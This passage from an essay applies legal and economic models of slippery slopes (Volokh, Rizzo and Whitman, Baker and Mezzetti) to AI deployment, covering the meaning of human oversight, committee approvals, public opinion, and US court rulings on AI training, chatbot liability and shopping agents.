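Users could be a much larger constituency than companies and investors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many people had grown attached to, with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026 despite further protests.

The protests showed that people will resist losing an AI system they use, which makes A harder to reverse. But the protesters were asking OpenAI to bring back an older model, not to give its models more autonomy, and some would presumably have been happy if the company had changed nothing.

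As more people use a service, support for keeping it can grow much faster than support for giving it more power. Suppose 80% of an AI assistant's users oppose banning it, but only 30% want it to be allowed to spend users' money without asking. Among non-users, the figures are 20% and 10%. If half of voters use the assistant, 50% of voters oppose the ban and 20% support the spending power. If 80% of voters use it, opposition to the ban rises to 68%, but support for the spending power rises only to 26%. In a majority vote, the ban would then fail, but so would a proposal to let the assistant spend money without asking.

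These numbers are invented. To get real ones, researchers would need to ask the same people both questions before and after they started using AI. A company also doesn't need a majority. If 26% of people will pay for an assistant that spends their money, that may be enough customers.

### People who oppose it

Deployment also creates opponents, and in 2026 the most successful were people who didn't want a data centre nearby. WYSU (2026) describes a May demonstration at the Utah state capitol against a data centre. In November, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan, and NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict them. Texas paused grid approvals in August, though concerns about electricity supply could explain that as well as pressure from residents.

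Many of these people worry about electricity bills and water. They may have no view on whether a hospital should send AI-written letters unsigned, and some of them probably use ChatGPT. But if they stop enough data centres, AI companies will have less computing power to serve more customers, which can slow the spread of AI.

Parents, workers who fear for their jobs, and writers and artists whose work trained the models have complaints more directly about AI itself. Politicians noticed at least some of them. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, whereas between 2020 and 2024 Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech. The group wants politicians to believe that this message wins, and its first figure counts races while its second counts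 advertisements, but the way it counted is unlikely to explain all of such a large increase.

AI companies' employees are the least expected opponents. Volokh assumed that workers in a new industry tend to support their employers' politics, and no doubt many do. But some AI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement on the pace of AI development, in July 2026, and OpenAI's staff helped cost Leading the Future $25 million. These employees are few but hard to replace, and a company can't easily dismiss them as ignorant about AI.

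### Which side is growing faster

In visible American politics, the AI industry's opponents grew faster than its supporters during 2026. The industry's side began the year with more money, but donors were withdrawing by the end. Public First outspent Leading the Future, and a new group, Guardrails Alliance, started in June to oppose industry-backed candidates. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In another exit-poll result, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

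But exit polls taken on one day can't show a trend, and nobody has measured how quickly users' political support for AI is growing. People who are content with a service have little reason to march or give money unless somebody threatens to take it away, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. So counts of protests and advertisements will tend to miss them. A serious attempt to restrict chatbots that people already use would give a better idea of their strength.

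It is also hard to tell how much of the opposition came from deployment itself. To help separate residents' anger from the national mood, researchers could compare the swing to Democrats in districts that had gained a data centre with the swing in similar districts that hadn't. If the two swings were about equal, the data centres probably created fewer opponents than the winning candidates believe.

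## When accepting one argument makes another harder to refuse

People who adopt a policy usually have to give a reason for it, and anyone who wants to go further can then use the same reason. Rizzo and Whitman base their account of slippery slopes on this. They ask which arguments people will find convincing, whereas Volokh mostly asks how people will vote after a first step.

### Decisions, rules, theories and research programmes

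In Rizzo and Whitman's model, people justify decisions with rules, and those rules with theories. They choose their theories within a research programme, the broad assumptions shared by a community such as judges or economists.

Suppose one car runs into the back of another. A court makes the rear driver pay (the decision) because drivers who hit the car in front are liable (the rule). The rule makes sense if the law should keep the total cost of accidents and precautions low (the theory) and the rear driver can most easily prevent such accidents. That theory belongs to the economic analysis of law, a research programme whose members agree that the law should promote efficiency but often disagree about which rules do.

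The theory matters because it determines which cases look alike. An orange resembles a banana because both are fruit, and a banana resembles a cigar because of its shape, but that doesn't make an orange resemble a cigar. If the hospital's managers approved AI-drafted discharge letters because a doctor signs each one, an unsigned letter is a different case. It may look like the same case if their reason was that the drafts contain few mistakes. Anyone who predicts that the drafts will lead to unsigned letters therefore needs to know which theory the managers hold.

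### Precedents that drift

The paradox of the heap starts from the idea that removing one grain of sand from a heap always leaves a heap. If we apply that idea often enough, we have to call a single grain a heap. Rizzo and Whitman think precedents can work the same way.

In one model, every possible case has a score from 0, the clearest case for refusing something, to 1, the clearest case for allowing it. Two cases count as alike if their scores differ by less than 0.1. A judge allows a case that scores 0.95. The next scores 0.90, so he follows the precedent and allows it too. If each later case scores 0.05 lower than the one before and he keeps following precedent, after 17 steps he allows a case that scores 0.10, which he would have refused if it had come first.

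He wrongly assumes that if each case is similar to the one before it, it must also be similar to the first. The third case, at 0.85, is already too far from the first to count as similar. He would stop there if he compared each new case with the original, but looking back over the whole series takes effort.

The slide also needs many intermediate cases. If the second case had scored 0.80, the precedent wouldn't have covered it. The slide's direction depends on where the series starts. A judge who began by refusing a case at 0.05 could drift towards refusing cases he ought to allow.

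### Public health care and lifestyle rules

Rizzo and Whitman's example of altered incentives is public health care, which gives voters a financial reason to regulate other people's unhealthy habits. This reason becomes stronger if some people take more risks because they no longer pay for their own treatment. Voters don't need to understand that the public scheme caused the extra cost, as long as they dislike the cost and think that, say, limits on fatty food would reduce it.

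This is close to Volokh's cost-lowering slope, except that the food limits needn't become any cheaper to impose. They become more valuable to taxpayers.

Rizzo and Whitman's evidence is California's motorcycle helmet law, which took effect in 1992. Legislators passed it partly to save public money, because fewer than half of hospitalised riders had private insurance. This shows that legislators consider such costs when they regulate risky behaviour, but not how often they would have left people alone without those costs.

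### Two majorities and a result that almost nobody wants

Rizzo and Whitman's third process, "separately validated propositions", combines two decisions that different majorities support. In their example, a country considers more generous welfare and then tighter limits on immigration.

| Share of voters | Ranking, from best to worst | Vote for generous welfare? | Then vote for immigration limits? | Prefer both to the status quo? |
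|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | Welfare alone, status quo, both | Yes | No | No |
| 49% | Status quo, both, welfare alone | No | Yes | No |
| 2% | Both, welfare alone, status quo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total in favour | | 51% | 51% | 2% |

Each policy passes with 51% of the vote, although 98% of voters prefer the status quo to having both. The 49% who want welfare alone fail to predict how the others will vote once welfare is in place. If they foresaw the result, they would oppose the welfare bill, and it would get 2% of the vote.

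The obvious objection is that 98% of voters could vote to go back. Rizzo and Whitman reply that reversing a policy is often expensive. That may be true if families have come to depend on the benefits, but the expense would have to be enormous to change the minds of almost half the electorate. The process is more believable when a smaller majority opposes the combination.

Accepting one argument can also make another harder to refuse in courts, where a few judges may be enough to establish each proposition. When Rizzo and Whitman wrote, *Roe v. Wade* protected abortion partly on the ground that a fetus is not a legal person, while judges in some criminal cases treated a fetus as a person if an attacker or a drunk driver had killed it. Supporters of abortion rights had reason to fear that the criminal cases would eventually undermine *Roe*. The Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in 2022 on other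 grounds, and the majority said it took no view on whether a fetus has the rights of a person.

### How exceptions become easier to make

The last process, "Humean beneficence", is named after the philosopher David Hume, who thought that kindness comes naturally, while justice is useful only if people follow its rules even when a particular result seems harsh. A judge may therefore want to make an exception for someone who deserves sympathy, but worry about looking like a renegade.

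Suppose making an exception lowers a judge's reputation by 10 points, and each earlier exception reduces that loss by 1. Three judges value being merciful at 11, 8 and 5 on the same scale. At first only the most merciful judge makes exceptions. After he has made three, the loss is down to 7, so the second judge starts making exceptions too. After six exceptions in total, the loss is 4, and the third judge joins them. All three value mercy exactly as much as they did before. They may even think the courts now make too many exceptions, yet keep making them because each bears little of the harm his own exceptions cause.

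The same could happen with signatures on discharge letters. The first manager to let a letter go out unsigned on a busy night takes a personal risk, but the twentieth can defend the decision by pointing to the 19 managers who did it before.

### When slides are more likely

Rizzo and Whitman name four conditions that make slides more likely, other things being equal:

- **Rival theories.** If one judge thinks the first case is like the second, and another thinks the second is like the third for a different reason, together they can connect cases that neither would have connected alone.
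- **A vague theory.** In the 18th century, "duress" could release someone from a contract only if he had been imprisoned or feared for his life or limbs. By the late 20th century it covered any wrongful threat that overcame his free will.
- **A clear theory that is hard to apply.** "Choose the most efficient rule" is fairly clear, but a court sees only the disputes that reach it. It can't measure efficiency across all the others, so it will probably copy earlier rulings.
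- **A loose research programme.** If a community accepts new theories easily, it will have more rival theories.

The last of the four conditions seems to work mainly through the first, so they are not really four separate warnings. But people can look for all four before a slide begins, which makes them more useful than a list of past slides.

Rizzo and Whitman cover some mechanisms that Volokh mostly leaves out, such as exceptions that make later exceptions more respectable. But their scheme does not easily account for voters who ignore small changes, a lobby that looks unbeatable, or an electorate that has changed since the first vote. In those cases, B can pass without anyone finding the argument for it more convincing than before. When Rizzo and Whitman returned to the subject in 2009, they borrowed several of Volokh's mechanisms.

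### From the cafeteria to the ban

That later article, Rizzo and Whitman's *Little Brother Is Watching You*, is about what they call the new paternalism. Its best-known supporters, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, want to help people make choices that are better by their own standards while leaving them free to choose otherwise. A cafeteria might put fruit before cake, or an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out.

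Rizzo and Whitman object that Thaler and Sunstein measure freedom by the burden of opting out, which puts very different policies on one continuous scale, with no point marking where advice becomes coercion. At one end is a cafeteria's fruit display, which diners can easily walk past. Further along are rights that workers can waive only after seeing a lawyer and waiting 21 days, and at the far end are outright bans, which people can defy if they accept the penalty.

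They also describe how a reason can lose its limits as people repeat it. Colin Camerer and his colleagues proposed that a policy is justified if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

where *p* is the share of people who choose irrationally, *B* is what each of them gains from the policy, and *C* is what it costs everyone else. But they also wrote that a policy is probably beneficial as long as *p* is above zero, and that doesn't follow. If 10% of people gain 50 each and the other 90% lose 10 each, the average gain is 5 and the average loss is 9. With those gains and losses, *p* would have to be above about 17%. Camerer and his colleagues clarified the point in their next paragraph, but Rizzo and Whitman expect politicians to remember the simpler version.

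The main historical example is smoking. American regulators separated smokers from other airline passengers in 1973, banned smoking on domestic flights of under two hours in 1988, and extended the ban to all domestic flights in 1990 and to international ones in 2000. Campaigners at first defended bans in public places mainly as protection for bystanders. After studies found that the bans also led smokers to smoke less, campaigners began to cite this as a benefit in itself. That reason also supports bans on beaches, where bystanders face little risk. The change of reasons is fairly well documented, but the airline bans are weaker evidence of a slope, since concern for other passengers could explain every step.

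In a reply in Cato Unbound (2010), Thaler dismissed slippery-slope worries as "nudgephobia", the fear of being gently nudged down a slope while standing on a flat surface. Whitman answered in Cato Unbound's *My Fears Affirmed* (2010) that Thaler kept returning to harmless private examples like the cafeteria and ignored the rest of the agenda.

US pension law has since partly followed the sequence Rizzo and Whitman imagined, in which the government would first require automatic enrolment, then require contributions that rise automatically, and finally remove the right to opt out. In 2022 Congress passed the SECURE 2.0 Act, which requires most new workplace retirement plans to include both automatic enrolment and rising contributions. Employees can still opt out of both. Legislators have therefore restricted employers as predicted, but have not forced employees to save. They may have acted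 because automatic enrolment had worked well, in which case the earlier voluntary schemes led to the law by providing good evidence for it.

### How far "human oversight" can stretch

The term "human oversight" of AI is vague in the way that Rizzo and Whitman warn about. A person might approve each action in advance, review it soon afterwards, check a random sample, or merely be able to switch the system off. Each is a little looser than the one before, but people call all of them "human oversight." The first three are successive phases of Utah's prescription pilot.

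The law leaves much of this range open. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively during use. They must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it, in ways that suit its risk and autonomy. The article doesn't generally require anyone to approve each output. If it applied to the hospital's letters, managers who stopped requiring signatures could argue that a supervisor with a stop button was enough oversight.

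The same article is much more precise about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for uses such as policing. "Two people" is much harder to interpret loosely than "effectively", so slippage there is more likely to come through the exceptions.

The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify those levels or require a person to approve every strike. The limit on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's contract with the department depends on law and department policy. If officials came to accept less human judgment as "appropriate", the contract might permit more autonomy in weapons even though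 its wording stayed the same.

Vague wording makes such drift possible but doesn't prove that it has happened. The phrase was already in the department's 2012 directive, and the department may always have meant it to cover a wide range of weapons. Evidence of drift would be a series of approvals in which officials justified each new weapon by its similarity to the last. Legislators can also narrow a vague term, as Utah's draft bill on clinical AI does with "meaningful review".

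Even a precise rule can be hard to apply. Suppose a doctor must read every discharge letter, and her daily load rises from 20 letters to 200. At two minutes each, 200 letters would take 400 minutes. If she has only an hour, she can spend 18 seconds on each. The hospital can still report that a doctor read every letter, even though oversight has weakened without anyone deciding to reduce it.

### Approving access and autonomy separately

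Wider access and greater autonomy can combine in the same way as the welfare and immigration policies. In a hypothetical case, a hospital's AI system writes 10,000 discharge letters a year, using only the notes from each patient's current stay, and a doctor signs every letter. The data committee then lets the system read patients' full medical histories because it expects the doctors to remove anything that shouldn't go out. Separately, the clinical committee drops the signatures, relying on a trial conducted before the system could read the histories.

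Suppose that, with full histories, 1% of the drafts mention something the patient wanted to keep private, such as an old psychiatric diagnosis, and that doctors catch 95% of these.

| Private details sent out each year | A doctor signs | Nobody signs |
|---|---|---|
| Current notes only | 0 | 0 |
| Full medical history | 5 | 100 |

The data committee accepted 5 disclosures a year, and the clinical committee thought it was accepting none. Together they allowed 100. Unlike the voters in the welfare example, the two committees needn't disagree about anything. Both might have rejected the combination if asked.

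The first approval can raise the chance of getting both changes even if it doesn't influence the second committee. Suppose the data committee has a 30% chance of approving full histories and the clinical committee has an independent 50% chance of dropping the signatures. The chance of getting both is 15% at first, and rises to 50% once the data committee approves.

Organisations don't always divide decisions this way. When Utah allowed AI to write new acne prescriptions, one state office decided both what the system could prescribe and how closely doctors would review it, so it knowingly approved the combination. A company may be more exposed if one administrator connects an AI system to its records for hundreds of employees and a different manager later lets the system act without sign-off. To show that this had happened, we would need the records of both approvals and evidence that neither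 person had considered what the other was allowing.

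## How court decisions extend to new cases

In the United States, a court must follow rulings by the courts above it. Lawyers call these rulings binding precedent. Federal trial courts in California, for example, must follow the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states. Other rulings are only persuasive, so a judge in Delaware may adopt a Californian judge's reasoning or ignore it.

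A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. A settlement sets no precedent, because no judge decides who was right. Even when a ruling is binding, later courts must follow only the reasoning that the result depended on, and lawyers often disagree about what that reasoning was.

People often warn that one court decision will "set a precedent" for another that they fear. For example, if the Supreme Court allows a ban on racial, sexual and religious insults because insults add little to political debate, lower courts might have to uphold bans on all kinds of insult for the same reason. Volokh calls this a legal-effect slope. Supporters of the first ban can avoid it by asking the Court to rely on a narrower reason, such as that only bigoted insults have so little value. Precedent would then not require courts to uphold the broader bans, and anyone who still fears those bans has to explain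 why later judges would go further than they must.

### Nine Justices and two votes

Later judges may extend a ruling because they think its limit treats similar cases differently. In Volokh's example, the Court currently protects all insults (0). Four Justices want to punish as many insults as possible. The other five prefer 0 to B but disagree about A. Volokh allows any split among these five, and the table assumes two and three.

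| Justices' view | Number | Ranking | 0 to A | A to B | 0 to B directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect all insults, but singling out bigoted ones is worst | 2 | 0, B, A | No | Yes | No |
| Punish only bigoted insults, or else none | 3 | A, 0, B | Yes | No | No |
| Punish as many insults as possible | 4 | B, A, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | | | 7–2 | 6–3 | 4–5 |

The Court would reject B if someone proposed it directly, but it reaches B in two steps, even though no Justice has retired or changed their mind. The three Justices who wanted A end up with the result they like least. Both steps pass by at least 5–4, no matter how the five divide.

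Five Justices still prefer 0 to B, so they could vote to return to 0. Volokh answers that B survives if even one of them follows precedent against her own preference. For the Court to reach B in the first place, the two Justices who dislike A must also be willing to drop its limit.

Judges may be especially prone to this kind of slope because they have to publish reasons, and a compromise that looks sensible to a legislator can look illogical in a written opinion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Equality Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* suggests that this happened in American free speech law. The Court first protected political advocacy unless it created a "clear and present danger". In 1948 it extended the protection to entertainment, largely because the two were hard to tell apart, and it later protected most sexual material too. In 1951 Justice Douglas wrote that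 obscenity was "beyond the pale", but he later voted reliably to protect sexual material. His own views seem to have changed, so a dislike of unequal treatment may not fully explain the extension.

### How a limit drops out

Judges may also extend a ruling because they respect its reasoning. They hesitate to rely on their own moral judgment, and may treat a precedent as evidence that its principle is right, much as voters do with a law. A later judge may find the principle more convincing than the limits the earlier court placed on it, and so extend it further. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* gives this risk as a possible reason why the Supreme Court has refused to create exceptions to free speech that lack a clear boundary. In *Hustler v. Falwell*, the Justices would not let a preacher collect damages for an outrageous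 parody, because they doubted that any standard could distinguish it from ordinary political cartoons.

The public can also forget a limit on a ruling, as happened with *Smith v. Maryland*, the 1979 decision on dialled telephone numbers. The Court relied partly on the fact that callers knew the phone company recorded the numbers. Once people forgot that, they remembered only the Court's two other main reasons, that the numbers revealed little about a conversation and that people who hand information to a company can't expect it to stay private. Those reasons seemed to cover even records that most people didn't know anyone was keeping.

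Judges can recover a limit that the public has forgotten because they can still read the old opinion. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 not to extend *Smith* to mobile phone location records, partly because those records reveal so much about a person's life. Even so, the government had been able to argue for the extension for decades.

Courts also tolerate small extensions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* points out that judges on a panel can't debate every detail of a colleague's draft, and don't want to annoy someone they must keep working with. A judge who finds four earlier rulings on similar facts may accept them all without much thought, and save her scepticism for one that differs from the rest. Judges also like to present a decision as fully within precedent, so they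 may widen a rule and write as if it had always been that wide. This makes the slope hard to detect afterwards, because judges don't acknowledge the change in their opinions.

### When courts borrow from legislatures

A statute can influence how courts decide cases it doesn't cover. In *Moragne v. States Marine Lines* (1970), the Supreme Court considered whether maritime law allowed a wrongful-death claim. No statute settled the question, but every state had passed a law allowing such claims on land, and Congress had allowed them in several other settings. Justice Harlan concluded that refusing such claims had become the exception, and the Court allowed this one.

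In *Baker v. State* (1999), the Vermont Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples must get all or most of the legal benefits of marriage. The state had argued that it preferred children to grow up with a mother and a father. The court answered that the state could hardly have such a policy, because the legislature had removed the barriers to adoption by same-sex couples in 1996. It also cited laws against discrimination and hate crimes. A legislator who supported the adoption change but opposed anything like marriage for same-sex couples had therefore weakened the state's case for keeping marriage as it was.

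Volokh notes that people elsewhere had dismissed as "arrant nonsense" the idea that a hate-crime law would lead towards gay marriage. He accepts that the Vermont court might have reached the same result without the earlier laws. But the judges evidently expected the argument from those laws to persuade some readers, so legislators can reasonably worry about how a court will use a compromise. Courts can reduce that worry by not insisting that all of a state's laws be consistent with one another.

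### A model of persuasion by analogy

Baker and Mezzetti (2020), in *Analogical Persuasion*, show that a slippery-slope argument can persuade a judge simply because she dislikes treating like cases differently, even if she never misreads a precedent or changes her values.

In one model, cases lie on a line from 0 to 1 according to how likely the judge thinks it is that forbidding them would be right. She is sure that she should allow the instant case, at 0, and forbid the danger case, at 1. An advocate who wants her to forbid the instant case raises a hypothetical case between them, and she has to decide all three. If the hypothetical case is at 0.6, she thinks there is a 60% chance that forbidding it would be right.

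Suppose she incurs a loss of 1 for a wrong decision in any case and a loss of 5 for deciding two identical cases differently. The loss from inconsistency falls as the cases get further apart, and reaches zero when the two are the instant case and the danger case. The table gives her expected losses.

| Hypothetical case at | Allow all three | Forbid only the danger case | Allow only the instant case | Forbid all three |
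|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | **0.6** | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | **1.3** | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 | **1.4** |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.4 | **0.6** | 1.1 |

If the hypothetical case is at 0.6, forbidding all three cases gives the judge a loss of 1 for a certain mistake in the instant case and 0.4 for a possible mistake in the hypothetical one. That is the smallest loss available to her, so the advocate wins. He wins with any hypothetical case between 0.5 and 0.8. At 0.9 the judge can easily distinguish the hypothetical case from the instant case, and at 0.1 she can easily distinguish it from the danger case. At 0.3 she allows all three, including the danger case, so an advocate who picks a poor analogy may help bring about the result he warned against.

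Opponents of a slippery-slope argument can answer with another analogy. When the Supreme Court considered same-sex marriage, Chief Justice Roberts warned that the majority's reasoning would also support marriage between three people. Supporters replied that a Court that let states ban same-sex marriage would have to let them ban interracial marriage too. In the model, such a reply always works if the judge cares equally about every case, because forbidding the instant case would now mean making two clear mistakes. If she cares only about the instant case and the danger case, the opponent does better not to reply, since every extra case raises the penalty for being inconsistent.

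The model qualifies Schauer's claim that slippery-slope arguments depend on distrust of later decision-makers, because its judge expects to decide all the cases herself and trusts her own judgment. But the paper is preliminary and contains no data, so it doesn't show how much real judges would sacrifice for consistency. The model also assumes that the judge must eventually decide every case an advocate raises. Baker and Mezzetti think this will often be true even of courts that choose their own cases, but such a court can wait for years, and its judges may have changed by then.

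### Which AI rulings other courts must follow

American courts have begun to decide who may use copyrighted works to train AI, who is liable for what chatbots do, and whether AI agents may use websites whose owners object. Most of the early rulings came from trial courts, so they bind only the parties to each case.

| Case | Court and date | Decision | Courts that must follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
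| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Federal trial court in Florida, May 2025 | Claims over a chatbot's design may proceed | None |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Federal trial court in California, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not | None |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Federal trial court in California, June 2025 | Training was fair use on the evidence these authors gave | None |
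| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Ninth Circuit, August 2026 | The user, not the AI company, probably "accessed" Amazon's computers | Federal trial courts in nine western states |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Third Circuit, September 2026 | Training a rival search tool on legal summaries was not fair use | Federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware |

### Training on copyrighted works

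American law permits copying without the owner's permission if it is fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the work. These factors leave plenty of room for disagreement.

Ross Intelligence built a search tool that answered legal questions with passages from existing judgments. To train it, the company used about 25,000 memos based on headnotes, the short summaries that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas declined to rule for Thomson Reuters without a trial. A trial judge's first ruling does not necessarily bind that judge, however. Lerner David's *AI Training Held To Constitute Copyright Infringement* (2025) reports that Bibas largely reversed himself in February 2025 and decided that the copying was not fair use.

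Bibas pointed out that Ross's tool was not generative AI, which produces new text. Four months later, two judges in San Francisco ruled in cases against companies whose models were generative. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup compared training a model on books to teaching schoolchildren to write, and thought authors could not object to the resulting competition in either case. Two days later, in *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because teaching children to write doesn't enable one person to produce countless competing books. Meta won only because the authors who sued had offered the wrong arguments and too little evidence of harm to their sales. Chhabria wrote that his ruling did not establish that Meta's training was lawful.

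Within two days of Alsup's ruling for AI developers, Chhabria, a judge in the same court, disagreed with its reasoning. Both judges were free to choose their own analogy, and Chhabria's led him to expect that many developers would lose future cases. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books. The settlement may encourage other authors to sue, but it gives judges no reason to rule for them.

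On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld Bibas's decision in the first federal appeals court ruling on fair use in AI training. According to a Third Circuit transcript (2026), Ross's lawyer had told the judges that their own April ruling in *ASTM v. UpCodes* required them to reverse, but the panel wasn't persuaded. Judges can disagree about what a precedent requires, even when it is recent and binding.

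National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* quotes the court calling the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross's tool did much the same job as Westlaw, and Ross could have trained it on the judgments themselves, which are free. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* explains that the court distinguished Ross's tool from systems that generate original expression, and left open whether training those systems is fair use. The appeals court upheld the first ruling but limited its scope, so the decision did not affect the developers' wins in California.

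The Third Circuit's reasoning about licence fees could spread further. The court counted damage to a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data. If lost licence fees count as harm, almost any author whose work a company uses without paying can claim some. Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count such fees. A careful judge could reconcile the rulings by counting lost fees only when, as with Ross, the new use barely differs from the old one. A judge who counted the fees but overlooked that condition would extend the ruling to generative AI.

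The limit to non-generative AI is easy to forget. Lerner David's article mentions it, but the title doesn't. Volokh thinks that when several decisions share a label, people tend to remember what the decisions have in common and forget the limits specific to each, and "AI training" is such a label.

Other judges have had little time to use the decision. Scott (2026), in *3rd Circ. Westlaw AI Ruling Offers Tactics For Fair Use Fights*, reported on 2 December that the opinion, first filed under seal, was now public. The case has gone back to Delaware for a trial on the remaining issues and damages, according to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*.

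### Harm from chatbots

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbots, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment.

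These were decisions about whether the lawsuit could continue, and the company might still have won at trial. In January 2026 the two sides agreed to settle, along with Google and several other families. The settlement ended the best chance for an appeals court to adopt or reject Conway's reasoning for Florida and its neighbours.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had also killed himself, sued OpenAI in a California state court. They too claimed that a chatbot had a defective design, and other families have since brought similar suits. The theory has spread among lawyers, but these suits show only what plaintiffs hope courts will accept. California courts may find a Florida judge's ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

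Two days before Conway's ruling in *Garcia*, a Georgia state court rejected a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI over ChatGPT's false statement that he had embezzled money. OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes helped its defence. The ruling doesn't conflict with *Garcia* or belong to the same line of precedent, because the two cases raise quite different legal questions. A warning about errors may matter a great deal to whether readers believe a claim, and much less to whether an app is safe for a lonely teenager.

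Legislation may prove more influential than *Garcia*. California passed a law in 2025 that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If many states did the same, a judge in a state without such a law could reason as Harlan did in *Moragne* and conclude that developers generally owe their users this protection. A developer that accepts one state's rule because it is cheap to follow might consider that possibility. For parents who want stricter rules, it is a reason to support even a modest law.

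### AI agents on other companies' websites

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things for her. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against accessing computers without permission. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred the assistant from Amazon while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the ruling implies that an agent might break the law even with the user's permission if the website has refused it access.

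If other judges had followed Chesney, any website could have shut out its customers' agents. But on 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. The judges thought Amazon would probably lose because the customer was the one who "accessed" its computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that they rejected the claim under California's computer-access law for the same reason. California's own courts can still disagree on that claim.

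Amazon had a promising precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the Ninth Circuit held that a company broke the same federal law by continuing to use Facebook accounts, with their owners' consent, after Facebook told it to stop. The question in that case was whether the company had permission, but according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the judges in Amazon's case asked who was doing the accessing. A court can keep a precedent from extending to a new case, without overruling it, by asking a different question.

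Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling and called Perplexity's assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues in the trial court, where new evidence about how the assistant works could still help Amazon.

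How far the ruling extends will depend on how later judges interpret the court's reasoning. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court decided only on the facts presented. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", since it needs directions from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers. But the court also warned that a ban would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", and that reason would apply to almost any agent.

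Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a particular kettle, which is close to the facts of the case. She then tells it to buy any good kettle, later to replace whatever breaks, and finally to run her household for a year, choosing the shops and opening accounts as needed. Each instruction is only a little vaguer than the one before, so a judge who compared each case only with the last might decide that the customer "accessed" every site the agent visited. Going back to the opinion would give the judge a good reason to stop somewhere, because the agent would by then be acting much more independently.

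The broad reading would free AI companies, but it may also make the customer liable when the agent goes somewhere it shouldn't, because she would legally be the one accessing each site. AI companies facing lawsuits like Garcia's might also cite the ruling to argue that users are responsible for what they do with a chatbot. That would stretch the ruling a long way, since the Ninth Circuit was interpreting the word "access" in a computer-intrusion law, and a court can decide whether a product is defective without asking who accessed anything.

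## Whether models of voters and legislators fit company decisions

Companies make most of the decisions about who may use an AI model and what it may do. Volokh built his models for legislatures and courts. He wrote that much of his analysis might also apply to executive and administrative decisions, but he hadn't studied those closely. He meant decisions by governments, and companies differ from governments in several ways that matter to his argument.

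### One boss instead of a majority

In the camera example, face recognition passes because 18% of voters change sides. A chief executive doesn't need a majority, so she can order face recognition on the first day if she thinks it is worth the money. She can also buy only cameras without worrying that a new majority will overrule her.

In a company, the people who fear a later step B usually have no vote on it or on the first step A. A safety researcher or a customer can only object, leave or ask for a law. The chief executive may also have intended B all along, in which case A raises the chance of B only if it makes her plan easier to carry out.

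Few chief executives have complete control. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within five days, after most of the company's employees threatened to leave. Boards can also have the divided majorities Volokh describes, but outsiders rarely see how their members vote.

Companies can reverse a decision faster than legislatures can. Volokh assumes that a new law needs 55% of the vote, which also makes B harder to repeal once it is the status quo. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off the same day, though it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The legislator in the earlier example valued A at 10 and expected a loss of 20 from it. If she thought there was an even chance that a company would withdraw B before it did any harm, the expected loss would fall to 10, equal to A's value, and she would have no reason to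 prefer either choice.

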